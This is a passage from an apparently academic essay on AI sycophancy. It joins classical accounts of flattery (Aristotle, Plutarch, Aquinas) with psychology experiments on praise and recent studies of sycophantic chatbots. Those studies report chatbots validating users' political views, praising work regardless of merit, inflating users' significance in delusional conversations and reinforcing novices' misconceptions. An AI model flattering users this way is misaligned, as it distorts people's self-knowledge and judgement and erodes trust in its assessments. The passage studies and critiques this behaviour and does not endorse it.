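He is lenient because he thinks no flatterer can make another person sin, since the person who hears the praise still chooses what to do. Eylon and Heyd report that he also thought quarrelling a worse sin than flattery, though a less shameful one. They side with the Greeks, because friends can quarrel and remain friends, whereas flattery replaces friendship with an imitation and deludes the person flattered.

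They disagree partly because they look at different things. Aquinas judges individual acts, mainly by the flatterer's intention and the purpose of the praise. Plutarch and Eylon and Heyd focus more on how flattery affects the recipient's ability to judge themselves and their friends. A compliment that is a trivial fault on its own could do real damage when someone hears it every day, and Aquinas leaves room for this when he recognises unintended harm. The Greek view is more useful for AI models, since a model's lack of bad intentions is little guide to its effects.

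### Whether an AI model can flatter

Aristotle's flatterer wants money, and the manipulative flatterer wants favours. An AI model presumably has neither motive, so if flattery requires a motive, a model may not flatter anyone.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, accept that conclusion. They trace "sycophant" to the Greek for someone who shows figs, probably an informer who accused people of breaking fig-export laws. The word later meant a deceiver and then a flatterer, but it always referred to a person acting for a purpose. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, likewise note that the traditional idea of sycophancy as calculated insincerity for gain assumes a human agent. Germani and Spitale would rather call models "complacent", meaning that they don't question users' claims or look for evidence against them. They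 worry that calling models sycophantic leads people to blame the model instead of the rewards its developers chose.

The warning about blame is sensible, but having nothing to gain doesn't rule out flattery. Aristotle's obsequious person has no ulterior motive either, and Aquinas observed that people generally use "flatterer" both for him and for the person who pleases others for gain. (Aquinas's English translators call the obsequious person "complaisant", which is closely related to the word Germani and Spitale propose.) The obsequious person does intend to please, though, so the objection has to be that models have no intentions at all.

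"Complacent" also describes only part of the behaviour. It fits a model's failure to criticise, but a merely complacent listener wouldn't volunteer that a team lead's complaint about a colleague proves exceptional leadership. The model isn't always just ignorant, either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model gives the right answer to a neutral question and then repeats the user's wrong one. This resembles lying in one respect, since the model can produce the truth but produces something else. Researchers can establish this without knowing anything about motives.

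Another possibility is that the developer is the flatterer and the model only delivers the flattery, as a letter delivers compliments. The historian Elizabeth Stice comes near this view in Genealogies of Modernity's *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, where she writes that AI "intends to flatter us" because the tendency is part of its design. A company has a motive to flatter, because it profits when users come back. If it knows that its model praises people indiscriminately and keeps the praise so that they return, it seems fair to call the company a flatterer.

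Often the developer has no such plan, though. Germani and Spitale point out that well-meaning developers can produce the same behaviour by accident, as OpenAI says it did with the GPT-4o update. Users of that version would have received the same praise if OpenAI had intended it. The developer also lacks the knowledge of the victim's particular vanity that, according to Eylon and Heyd, a manipulative flatterer typically exploits. They discuss the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville's claim that lawgivers flattered all of humanity into behaving morally, and object that flattery on that scale is hardly flattery any more. The same objection applies to a company with millions of users it has never met.

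The remaining option is to define flattery as praise that doesn't depend on merit. Plato had already defined it in a similar way, as serving pleasure without regard for what is better or worse, which requires no scheme. A reward model resembles his cook, who remembers what people liked but can't say whether it is good for them. Du and colleagues also define AI sycophancy by its orientation towards pleasing the user, whether or not the output is accurate.

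The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit offers a parallel. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process rewarded for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy fits the description of a bullshitter, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter".

Praise that is insensitive to merit must meet two further conditions to count as flattery. A birthday card that calls every recipient wonderful is insensitive to merit, but it misleads nobody. First, the praise must be there because it pleases people. Preference training can bring this about without anyone intending it, much as flowers came to have bright petals because these attracted bees. Second, the recipient must be able to mistake the praise for a real assessment, which is easy when a chatbot has just discussed the details of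 their quarrel. The second condition explains a sensible exception in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of AI models. Its instructions count disproportionate praise as flattery unless the user asked for a cheerleader.

A drawback of this definition is that much of what Eylon and Heyd say about the flatterer's character doesn't apply to a model. Without a flatterer who wants something, there is nobody to be indignant at, and a model presumably has no self-respect to lose by grovelling. Their argument about true compliments still applies, because it depends on whether the speaker would have said the same thing without the merit. Defining flattery as praise given regardless of merit is the best choice for studying what happens to users, but the developer's motives still matter for deciding whom to blame.

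### Three predicted harms

The most direct harm is a false view of oneself. Plutarch says that the flatterer always works against the maxim "Know thyself", because he leaves people ignorant of their own good and bad qualities. If Plutarch is right, people who use a flattering chatbot should come to rate themselves too highly and to be too sure that they behaved well. He also cites the philosopher Carneades, who said that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse throws anyone who can't ride. This suggests that the effect of flattery should last longest for qualities that the world doesn't readily test, such as fairness or kindness.

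Plutarch's evidence consists of stories about rulers such as Nero, who had many other reasons to think well of themselves. The stories illustrate how flattery might distort self-knowledge, but they can't show how often or how much it does.

Flattery may also imitate friendship. Eylon and Heyd take Plato's main insight to be that flattery replaces a human good with a substitute that people can barely tell apart from it. The flattered person gets the agreeable part of friendship without a friend's occasional objections. As with Plato's cook and doctor, people who have grown used to the substitute may find the real thing unpleasant. A chatbot user might then become less satisfied with friends, or less willing to discuss a quarrel with someone who could disagree.

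This prediction is less certain to hold for chatbots than the first. Eylon and Heyd say that flattery works only if the recipient believes the compliment is honest, and users know that they are talking to software. They can still take the software's verdict on a quarrel as impartial, perhaps more impartial than a friend's, but its praise should please them less. Eylon and Heyd quote George Bernard Shaw's remark that what really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering, and a chatbot that praises everybody can't offer that.

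The last harm is dependence on approval. Aristotle says that some people want honour from good and knowledgeable men to confirm their opinion of themselves, and so believe in their own goodness because others vouch for it. Eylon and Heyd argue that neither the obsequious flatterer nor the person who enjoys the flattery can maintain self-respect without reassurance. Such a person might keep returning to a chatbot to learn whether they had done well, even without thinking especially highly of themselves. The dependence could also spread beyond self-esteem. Stice, drawing on Machiavelli's and Erasmus's advice to princes, warns that a ruler who trusts flatterers about himself ends up accepting their judgement on everything else.

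Chatbots may be especially likely to produce this dependence. Aristotle describes the flatterer as a friend in an inferior position, whose opinion would normally carry little authority. A chatbot is just as deferential, but it also draws on extensive knowledge of law, medicine and psychology, so users can mistake its praise for expert judgement.

Chatbot users are also less prepared for flattery than princes were. Plutarch observed that flatterers gather around the rich and powerful and leave the poor and obscure alone. Powerful people often learn from experience to suspect compliments, as Eylon and Heyd note, and some end up unable to believe any praise. Most people who now receive daily compliments from a chatbot have never had a reason to learn that suspicion.

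## What experiments on praise and flattery between people found

Psychologists have found over decades of testing that people often warm to a flatterer whose motive is obvious. Eylon and Heyd's claim that flattery works only on someone who takes it for an honest compliment is therefore at best partly true. The effects of praise on the person who receives it are less clear. Some kinds of praise seem to make people avoid difficult tasks, yet feeling valued can make people more willing to admit that they might be wrong.

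### Why flattery works on people who see through it

Psychologists use the word ingratiation for attempts to make someone like you, usually to get something from them. Edward Jones started much of this research with his book *Ingratiation* (1964). He counted praising people and agreeing with their opinions among the main tactics, and a sycophantic AI model does both.

In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) pooled the results of earlier studies. Ingratiation slightly improved how people rated someone's performance and had a larger effect on how much they liked the person. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post that tabulates Gordon's figures, gives the number of studies as 69. Flattery was the most effective of the broad tactics (d = 0.31), followed by agreeing with the other person's opinions (d = 0.23).

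Flattery worked less well when people saw through it. Ingratiation had a negative effect on average in real workplaces, but not in laboratories. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that this difference disappears once the analysis accounts for how obvious the ingratiation was. Colleagues may be harder to flatter because they hear how the flatterer talks to everyone else, whereas a chatbot's users rarely see what it tells other people.

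The target of flattery is also easier to persuade than an onlooker. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews the reasons. Most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate and gives them no reason to question the flatterer's motives. They also tend to like anyone who likes them, and to feel that they owe something in return. Onlookers don't get the pleasure of the compliment, and they suspect the flatterer sooner. In the paper's experiments, with 4,612 people, observers often thought leaders naive for doing favours for flatterers. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) reports a similar difference in job interviews, where such tactics raised ratings more when the rater was also their target. Chatbots' own users are probably also more easily swayed by flattery than the readers who rated chatbots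 for the Social Sycophancy Scale.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), tested flattery that had an obvious motive. They gave people a leaflet in which a department store complimented them on their fashion sense. Some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably (HKUST, 2010).

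Chan and Sengupta concluded that flattery leaves a quick, automatic good impression, which they call an implicit attitude. People who think about the flatterer's motive then form a more sceptical explicit attitude. The good impression remains alongside the sceptical one, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in AMA's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*.

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. When other participants read that the flattering store had high prices and a narrow range of clothes, their considered opinion of it fell but their quick reaction stayed favourable.

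A simpler possible explanation for the coupon result is that people remembered the store as pleasant but forgot why they distrusted it, without holding two attitudes toward it. Either way, recognizing the flattery at the time protected them only temporarily. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* mentions a study of 55 students, so some samples may have been small. Preferring a store's coupon is also different from believing that you dress well, so these results are better evidence of how flattery benefits the flatterer than of how it affects self-regard.

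These experiments still weaken one reason for expecting praise from a chatbot to have little effect. Eylon and Heyd accept that people sometimes enjoy flattery they know to be insincere, and attribute this to the pleasure of being worth flattering or to a trace of honest admiration in the compliment. Neither explanation fits the printed leaflet very well, because it worked even though the store had never seen its readers and paid them all the same compliment.

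### Whether people want praise or confirmation

According to self-enhancement theory, people welcome praise because they want to think well of themselves. Those with low self-esteem should want it at least as much as anyone, because they have more to gain. Chan and Sengupta's work offers some support. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that the leaflet had a stronger effect on people who had just written about a part of their personality they would like to change, and a weaker effect on those who had written about a trait they valued. This support is limited because a few minutes of self-criticism is not the same as lasting low self-esteem.

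The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves. A stable self-image makes life more predictable, even if it is unflattering. The two theories predict the same thing for people who like themselves. But self-verification theory predicts that people who don't like themselves will find praise unconvincing or uncomfortable, and will prefer someone who shares their low opinion of themselves.

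If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", self-enhancement theory predicts that the user will feel relieved. But self-verification theory predicts that a user who firmly believes they are a bad friend will find the answer hollow and may trust the chatbot less.

Swann and colleagues suggested in *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990) that both theories are right, but at different moments. They let people choose between someone who had judged them favourably and someone who had not. People with a poor view of themselves tended to choose the favourable judge when they had little chance to think, and the unfavourable one when they could think it over. This resembles the response to the store leaflet, where people felt pleasure at once and doubts later. A user with low self-esteem might therefore enjoy a chatbot's compliment at first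 but reject it after thinking about it.

### Praise for ability and praise for effort

In the best-known experiment on how praise changes behaviour, reported in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) gave 128 American children aged 10 to 12 ten pattern puzzles, then told every child that they had done very well. About a third also heard "You must be smart at these problems", another third heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and the rest heard nothing more.

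The children then said whether they would rather do problems that would make them look good or problems they would learn a lot from. Next, they tried a much harder set, and the experimenter told them they had done "a lot worse". Finally, they tried a third set, as easy as the first.

| Extra praise after the first set | Chose problems that would make them look good | Wanted to take the problems home after failing (1 to 6) | Change in score from first set to third |
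|---|---|---|---|
| For intelligence | 67% | 3.25 | −0.92 |
| None | About half | 4.30 | +0.13 |
| For effort | 8% | 4.53 | +1.21 |

The children praised for intelligence did worse than those who heard no extra praise. The last column shows a gap of 2.13 problems between the two kinds of praise. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so Cohen's d is roughly 1.3, a very large effect for one sentence from a stranger.

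Mueller and Dweck think that praising children for intelligence teaches them to judge their ability by their results, so they take a good score to mean that they are clever and a bad one to mean that they aren't. Consistent with this, children praised for intelligence blamed their failure more on lack of ability, and less on lack of effort, than those praised for effort.

The harm was hard to see before the children failed. In a second experiment, 51 children received the same kinds of praise but answered the questions before any failure. The three groups enjoyed the puzzles about equally, had similar expectations for the next set and rated their performance similarly. The children praised for intelligence hadn't formed the inflated opinion of their work that Plutarch feared, but they coped less well with a setback.

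Much of the praise was also undeserved. The experimenter told all the children that they had solved at least 80% of the problems they answered, whatever their real score. On average, they had solved 5.2 out of 7.9, or about 66%. Every group heard this exaggeration, so it can't explain the differences between them. But because the praise didn't depend on merit, the experiment is more relevant to flattery than a study of earned praise would be.

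Later results have been much weaker. In *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, Li and Bates (2019) ran a series of studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. In the first, a close copy of the original experiment, the association between the type of praise and scores after failure was barely statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.049. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.) Praise had no detectable effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and explanations for failure. Two more studies with an extra comparison group found no effect on scores either.

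Praise may work differently in China, where parents use it more sparingly than American parents do, or the original study may have greatly overstated the effect. In other experiments, with children from preschool age upwards, praise for effort or method worked better than praise for the person, although in one this was true only for girls. Teenagers may take praise for effort as a hint that they lack talent. Praising ability probably makes some children more fragile, but a d of 1.3 is not a believable estimate of how much. A chatbot that praised effort instead of talent might not help its users much.

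### Inflated praise

Praise can also backfire by being too strong. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, define inflated praise as praise made extreme by a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". They first asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch parents, what they would say to imaginary children. Their praise was inflated 33% of the time for children with low self-esteem and 18% for those with high self-esteem. The researchers then filmed 114 parents giving their own children maths exercises at home. Children with lower self-esteem again received more inflated praise, even after the researchers accounted for how many answers they got right.

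Brummelman and colleagues asked 240 children at a science museum to copy Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. The researchers then gave each child a note from a professional painter they had invented. One version read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", another left out "incredibly", and a third didn't comment on the drawing. Afterwards, the children chose four times between drawing an easy picture and drawing a difficult one from which they would learn more.

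On average, the notes made no detectable difference to how many difficult pictures the children chose. But compared with plain praise, adding the word "incredibly" led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer difficult pictures and children with high self-esteem to choose more.

Inflated praise probably discouraged only a minority of the children, though the paper's title and most of its discussion concern them. The researchers could detect the harm only in children at least 1.3 standard deviations below the average for self-esteem, and the benefit only in those at least half a standard deviation above it. If self-esteem scores follow a bell curve, about one child in ten falls in the first group and three in ten in the second. The statistical evidence is also weak, with p-values of 0.039 for the trend after inflated praise and 0.037 for the opposite trend after plain praise.

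The experiment also tested whether praise strikes people with low self-esteem as false, as self-verification theory predicts. The children rated how sincere the painter's note was, and those with low self-esteem found "incredibly beautiful" as sincere as the others did. Brummelman and colleagues therefore think these children believed the praise and were afraid of failing to live up to it. This counts against the theory, but not decisively, because the questionnaire measured how children felt about themselves in general, and a child who is often unhappy with herself may still think she draws well.

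Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016), in *The Praise Paradox*, propose that lavish praise can create a downward spiral in insecure children. Adults praise the child to help, the praise makes the next failure more painful, the child's self-esteem falls, and the adults respond with more lavish praise. They cite evidence for the separate steps, but acknowledge that nobody knows how praise produces long-term effects. They also cite research in which extremely positive feedback made adults with low self-esteem worry about their future performance, so the problem may not be limited to children.

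Their explanation of why adults don't notice the harm also applies fairly well to AI models. A praised child smiles at once, but the harm appears later, after a failure that nobody connects with the praise. A company that trains its model on users' thumbs-up ratings is also relying on the immediate reaction. A model that responds to signs of insecurity with stronger praise would be making the same mistake as the Dutch parents, although these experiments can't show whether models do this.

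### When affirmation makes people more open

Other experiments suggest that feeling good about themselves makes people less defensive. According to self-affirmation theory, people need to feel that they are, on the whole, good and capable, and they resist unwelcome information because it threatens that feeling. If something reminds them of another part of their life that they are proud of, they can consider the information without losing that feeling.

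In a typical study, participants write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them and then read something unwelcome. Cohen, Aronson and Steele reported in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000) that this exercise made people more receptive to evidence against their own views on capital punishment. Such writing can also protect people from flattery. When Chan and Sengupta's participants wrote about one of their good traits before seeing the leaflet, its compliments no longer improved their quick reactions to the store, according to HKUST.

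The people in these studies affirmed themselves, did so truthfully, and usually wrote about something unrelated to the matter in dispute, so it doesn't follow that compliments from a chatbot would make users more open-minded. A chatbot that tells a woman she was right to shout at her sister is affirming the conduct she might need to reconsider. It would come closer to the experiments if it mentioned the years she has spent looking after their mother and then explained why her sister was hurt.

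In *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Promotes Intellectual Humility* (2018), Harry Reis and colleagues found that feeling understood, valued and supported by a partner increased people's intellectual humility. A plausible reason is that people who feel secure with someone have less need to prove that they are right.

This is probably the best evidence against treating all affirmation as harmful. It does not support flattery, because a husband can understand exactly why his wife shouted at her sister and still think she should apologise. He also knows her, so his good opinion of her has some value.

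Experiments with chatbots are needed to show whether a chatbot's support can make people humbler. Rehani and colleagues found that readers credited chatbots with empathy when the chatbots agreed with the user. If users make the same inference, they may feel understood merely because the model agreed with them. Feeling understood could then make them humbler while the agreement made them more sure of themselves, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

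### Early experiments with flattering computers

Researchers were testing flattery by computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise from the computer that they believed was sincere. Others received the same sort of praise but knew it was unrelated to their performance. The rest received generic feedback.

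Compared with the generic group, the people who received meaningless praise felt better, rated their own performance higher, enjoyed the interaction more and liked the computer more. They responded much like people who thought the praise was sincere. The effect went further than that of the store leaflet, because the flattery affected how people judged their own work as well as how they judged the flatterer. Du and colleagues suggest that people respond to computers out of social habit, without considering that a machine has no opinion of them.

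The experiment was far too small to show that sincere and insincere praise work equally well. With about 14 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size (d) was about 1.1 or more, so Fogg and Nass could easily have missed a substantial gap. They also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people, but the experiment had no human flatterer, so they were comparing their results with what other psychologists had reported.

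Fogg and Nass showed that praise can work even when people know that it comes from a machine and is meaningless. That should apply to today's models too, unless decades of living with computers have made people less responsive to praise from them. Their experiment can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it extends beyond the task. It also didn't test whether a machine can persuade people that they behaved well in a quarrel, because the computer only praised their work on a task.

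A modern chatbot may well be more persuasive. As Du and colleagues point out, users can treat it as an assistant, an expert or a confidant, sometimes within one conversation. The people in the 1997 experiment knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their work, but someone who has just described their business plan to a chatbot has good reason to think its praise is about the plan.

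## Whether AI flattery makes people rate themselves more highly

In Fogg and Nass's experiment, meaningless praise from a computer made people rate their own work on a task more highly. It would be more serious if a chatbot inflated people's opinion of their own intelligence or kindness, since they would carry that opinion into everything else they do. One team found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot had this effect, while another found no detectable effect after three weeks of such conversations. Both findings may be right, because the effect could be too small or too short-lived for the longer study to detect.

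### Brief conversations about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint released in September 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues still cited the preprint in 2026.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view on gun control, and another to question it and open the participant up to other perspectives. Other participants talked to the default chatbot or to a control chatbot that discussed pets. Participants rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

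The sycophantic chatbots made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The disagreeable ones made views less certain and, compared with the control, 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are modest, but they followed a single short conversation.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Iyer concludes that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. This may be true only of politics, where developers have good reason to keep their models from taking sides. When people asked for personal advice and GPT-4o gave a clear verdict, it usually sided with them.

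The sycophantic chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is evidence that flattery can raise self-ratings, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the rise or the comparison group.

The conversations were about public policy rather than the participants' abilities, so the effect apparently spread from people's opinions to their view of themselves. A chatbot that agrees with someone about healthcare may well call the argument thoughtful or compassionate, and the person could easily conclude that they are thoughtful or compassionate too. Plutarch worried most about praise of a person's character, but these experiments suggest that people may take praise for an opinion as praise for their character, even if the chatbot never praises their character directly.

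In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, the researchers separated two things a sycophantic chatbot does, validating the user's view and selecting facts that support it. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. For example, one sycophantic chatbot might tell a supporter of gun control that stricter laws go with fewer deaths, while another might say only that the concern was reasonable. Hedrih reports that the researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results didn't depend on one company's model.

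People who got facts from the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who got facts from the disagreeable one. The researchers found no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation instead accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. A model that never compliments users could therefore still push them towards more extreme views by selecting facts that support their existing views.

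Rathje and colleagues do not say in their abstract whether the facts or the validation raised self-ratings. Selective facts could make people feel intelligent, because the evidence always seems to support their views. They are less likely to explain the rise in self-rated empathy, since a statistic about gun deaths is not evidence that the user is kind. Validation seems a more likely cause of that rise, but this is a guess.

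Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the researchers had designed both to be biased. This may help explain why the flattery worked. Eylon and Heyd argue that a compliment has to pass for an honest judgement, and a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial has good reason to take its approval as honest.

### Three weeks of personal advice

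Ibrahim and colleagues cite the work on political conversations to explain why they measured self-ratings in their own trial. The results cover 1,364 people in four groups, which used a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with a chatbot had four weekly conversations of at least seven turns, each on a topic they chose from 16 on which people might want personal advice. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't use them to learn about the user or bring up past successes. A chatbot that remembers its users might flatter them more effectively.

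People in all four groups answered questions about their humility and rated themselves at the beginning and end of the three weeks. The researchers compared the groups' final answers, adjusting for where each person had started, which makes small differences easier to detect. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbot groups, so dropouts probably don't explain the results.

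Participants clearly noticed how the sycophantic AI treated them. Compared with users of the neutral AI, they felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and felt more understood. But by the end of the trial, the two groups saw themselves in much the same way:

| Outcome, sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | Cohen's d | p-value | Approximate 95% range for d |
|---|---|---|---|
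| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Self-rating against the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Self-rating against specific people in the participant's life | 0.11 | 0.080 | −0.01 to 0.23 |

The last column follows from the two before it, and contains the values of d that fit the data reasonably well. For example, a p-value of 0.263 means that the estimate lies about 1.12 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is roughly how far an estimate tends to stray by chance. One standard error is therefore

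0.06 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.054,

and the range is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.054.

Even the top of that range, 0.17, is below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that three weeks of flattery greatly inflates the typical user's self-image compared with three weeks of neutral conversation. A slight inflation, or a large one in a few people, is still possible.

Reis's research on couples found that feeling understood by a partner makes people humbler, but it left open whether feeling understood by a chatbot does the same. In the trial, it did not. The AI's constant agreement could have cancelled out a gain in humility, but that seems less likely because users of the sycophantic AI were not significantly more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

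Humility is also hard to measure with surveys, because a statement like "I admit when I'm wrong" is flattering to agree with. People who had come to think more highly of themselves might agree with it more strongly even if they had become less humble. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving participants good evidence against something they had said and recording whether they changed their minds.

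The trial's humility result covers only three weeks, but it doesn't support some experts' expectation of considerable harm. Ahmed of the University of Toronto, for example, warned in a report published by the radio station WYSU (2026) that people who receive constant validation stop questioning their own decisions. The trial is one of the closest tests of that claim so far.

The comparison with people participants knew is harder to interpret. If flattery had no effect and the two self-rating tests were independent, at least one would still produce a p-value of 0.08 or lower about 15% of the time. Even if the tendency is real, participants may have come to think less of the people they knew rather than better of themselves. That would fit with another result, that users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-life social contact.

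### Why the two studies differ

The simplest explanation is that flattery raises self-ratings slightly and the trial was not sensitive enough to show it. For the comparison with the average person, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size (d) was about 0.15 or more. If the true effect were 0.1, the trial would have missed it more than half the time.

The political experiments could have detected an effect of that size only by combining their data. The first experiment had about 270 people in each group. Without an adjustment for earlier self-ratings, a difference between two groups of that size has to reach a d of about 0.17 to be statistically significant. Pooling the sycophantic groups from all three experiments, and doing the same with the disagreeable groups, would lower the threshold to about 0.09. A true effect of around 0.1 would therefore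 be compatible with both studies. This explanation would not work if the rise that Rathje and colleagues found were as large as a d of 0.3.

The choice of comparison group could also produce the difference. If both of Iyer's figures for extremity are relative to the control, the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots ended up 4.96 points apart, and the disagreeable one accounted for nearly half of that gap. The same could be true of self-ratings, because people who have just spent several minutes having their beliefs questioned may feel less intelligent than usual. That would make the self-ratings of people who used a sycophantic chatbot look inflated by comparison.

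Ibrahim and colleagues have published data that could test this explanation, including self-ratings from the challenging group. If users of the sycophantic AI rated themselves much more highly than users of the challenging AI did, but no more highly than users of the neutral AI did, the choice of comparison would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The group without AI is also useful, because twelve conversations with an attentive neutral chatbot might themselves raise people's self-regard, and a comparison between two chatbots would miss any rise that both caused.

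The studies also covered different topics. People discussing abortion or gun control are usually defending a view they are proud of, whereas participants in the trial discussed questionable personal choices. A chatbot that defends someone's poor sleeping habits may make them feel less guilty without convincing them that they are better than the average person. Neither study can test this explanation, because neither randomly assigned people to political or personal topics. The trial covered a range of personal topics, but participants chose their own, so those who discussed friendships may already have differed from those who discussed sleep.

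Timing is another possible explanation, because the political experiments measured the effect of one brief conversation, whereas the trial compared self-ratings at the beginning and end of three weeks. Swann's experiments suggested that people with a poor view of themselves welcome praise at first but reject it after thinking about it. Similarly, users of the sycophantic AI in the trial felt better after each conversation, but their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different from that of the other users. Self-ratings may also rise briefly and then fall back, but the trial can't show this because the researchers didn't ask for self-ratings after each conversation.

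People may also learn to discount a chatbot's flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann proposed this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), after an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

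Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the conversations to drive them further apart. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but it still did not leave people further apart than they were with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users picked up useful information and allowed for the flattery they were used to. In line with this, the chatbot moved people further from their initial leanings if they used AI at least weekly.

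People may treat compliments in the same way. Participants in the trial had 12 conversations in which to learn that the chatbot praised everything, while those in the political experiments had only one. But users of the sycophantic AI in the trial felt more and more understood as the weeks went by, which counts against this explanation because it means they weren't growing tired of the approval. They might still have enjoyed it while giving it little weight as evidence about themselves. To find out, researchers would have to ask for self-ratings after every conversation and see whether an early rise fades.

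### Praise for people's own work

It is easier to test whether flattery gives people a false self-image by asking them to rate their work than by asking them to rate traits such as kindness. When someone's rating of their own kindness goes up, it is hard to tell whether they now rate themselves too highly or were too modest before. Independent judges can assess the quality of an essay or a computer program, and researchers can compare that assessment with the author's own opinion.

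Chatbots praise people for what they produce. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, includes a participant who had submitted a research proposal in difficult circumstances and was unhappy with its standard. The AI called the submission "monumental" and treated it as proof of the participant's resilience. This praised the participant's persistence rather than the proposal, so it could have been fair even if the proposal was poor. Many participants in the study felt reassured and motivated after such chats.

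Other praise is much harder to defend. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusions and found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP [intellectual property]". These are extreme cases, so the percentage can't be generalized to ordinary conversations. The logs also can't show how much the praise inflated users' opinions of their ideas, because someone already convinced of their own genius may draw more praise from a chatbot.

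In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked novices to debug machine-learning programs with the help of an AI model. A highly sycophantic model reinforced the novices' misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did worse. Most of them did not notice that it was sycophantic. A novice who doesn't notice has no reason to discount the model's approval, which limits how far Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation can apply. However, failing to notice flattery doesn't mean that the novices overrated their own programs.

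The essay experiment in *Algorithmic Self-Deception* comes closer to measuring whether AI flattery makes people rate themselves more highly. In it, 180 students at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cape Town in South Africa received AI feedback, human feedback or no feedback on their essays. The essays averaged 82.5% with AI feedback, 80.1% with human feedback and 73.2% with none. The students who received AI feedback were also more overconfident.

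The researchers did not vary how much the AI praised students, so praise may not have been the cause. Students may instead have credited themselves with improvements that the AI suggested. To separate these explanations, researchers could give every student the same corrections and add undeserved compliments for half of them.

Greater confidence after using a chatbot is also partly justified in some cases. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had talked to the default chatbot were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. On tasks with a correct answer, they also came closer to it by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot's information alone, without its flattery, could therefore have raised their confidence.

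Du and colleagues expect that, over a longer period, praise for people's work will first make them feel more capable, then overconfident as they keep hearing it. *Tailored to you* (2026) measured self-efficacy, the belief that one can accomplish what one sets out to do, in people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions. The chatbot personalised its replies using earlier conversations for one group and survey answers for another, and did not personalise them for a control group. By the fifth session, neither kind of personalisation had changed self-efficacy detectably (d = −0.09 and 0.00).

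That study varied how much information the chatbot had about its users, not how much it praised them, so it doesn't directly test Du and colleagues' prediction. A direct test would have people write a series of essays or programs, randomly vary how much undeserved praise a chatbot gives each person, and compare people's ratings of their own work with those of independent judges. If Du and colleagues are right, the gap between the ratings should widen with each piece of work.

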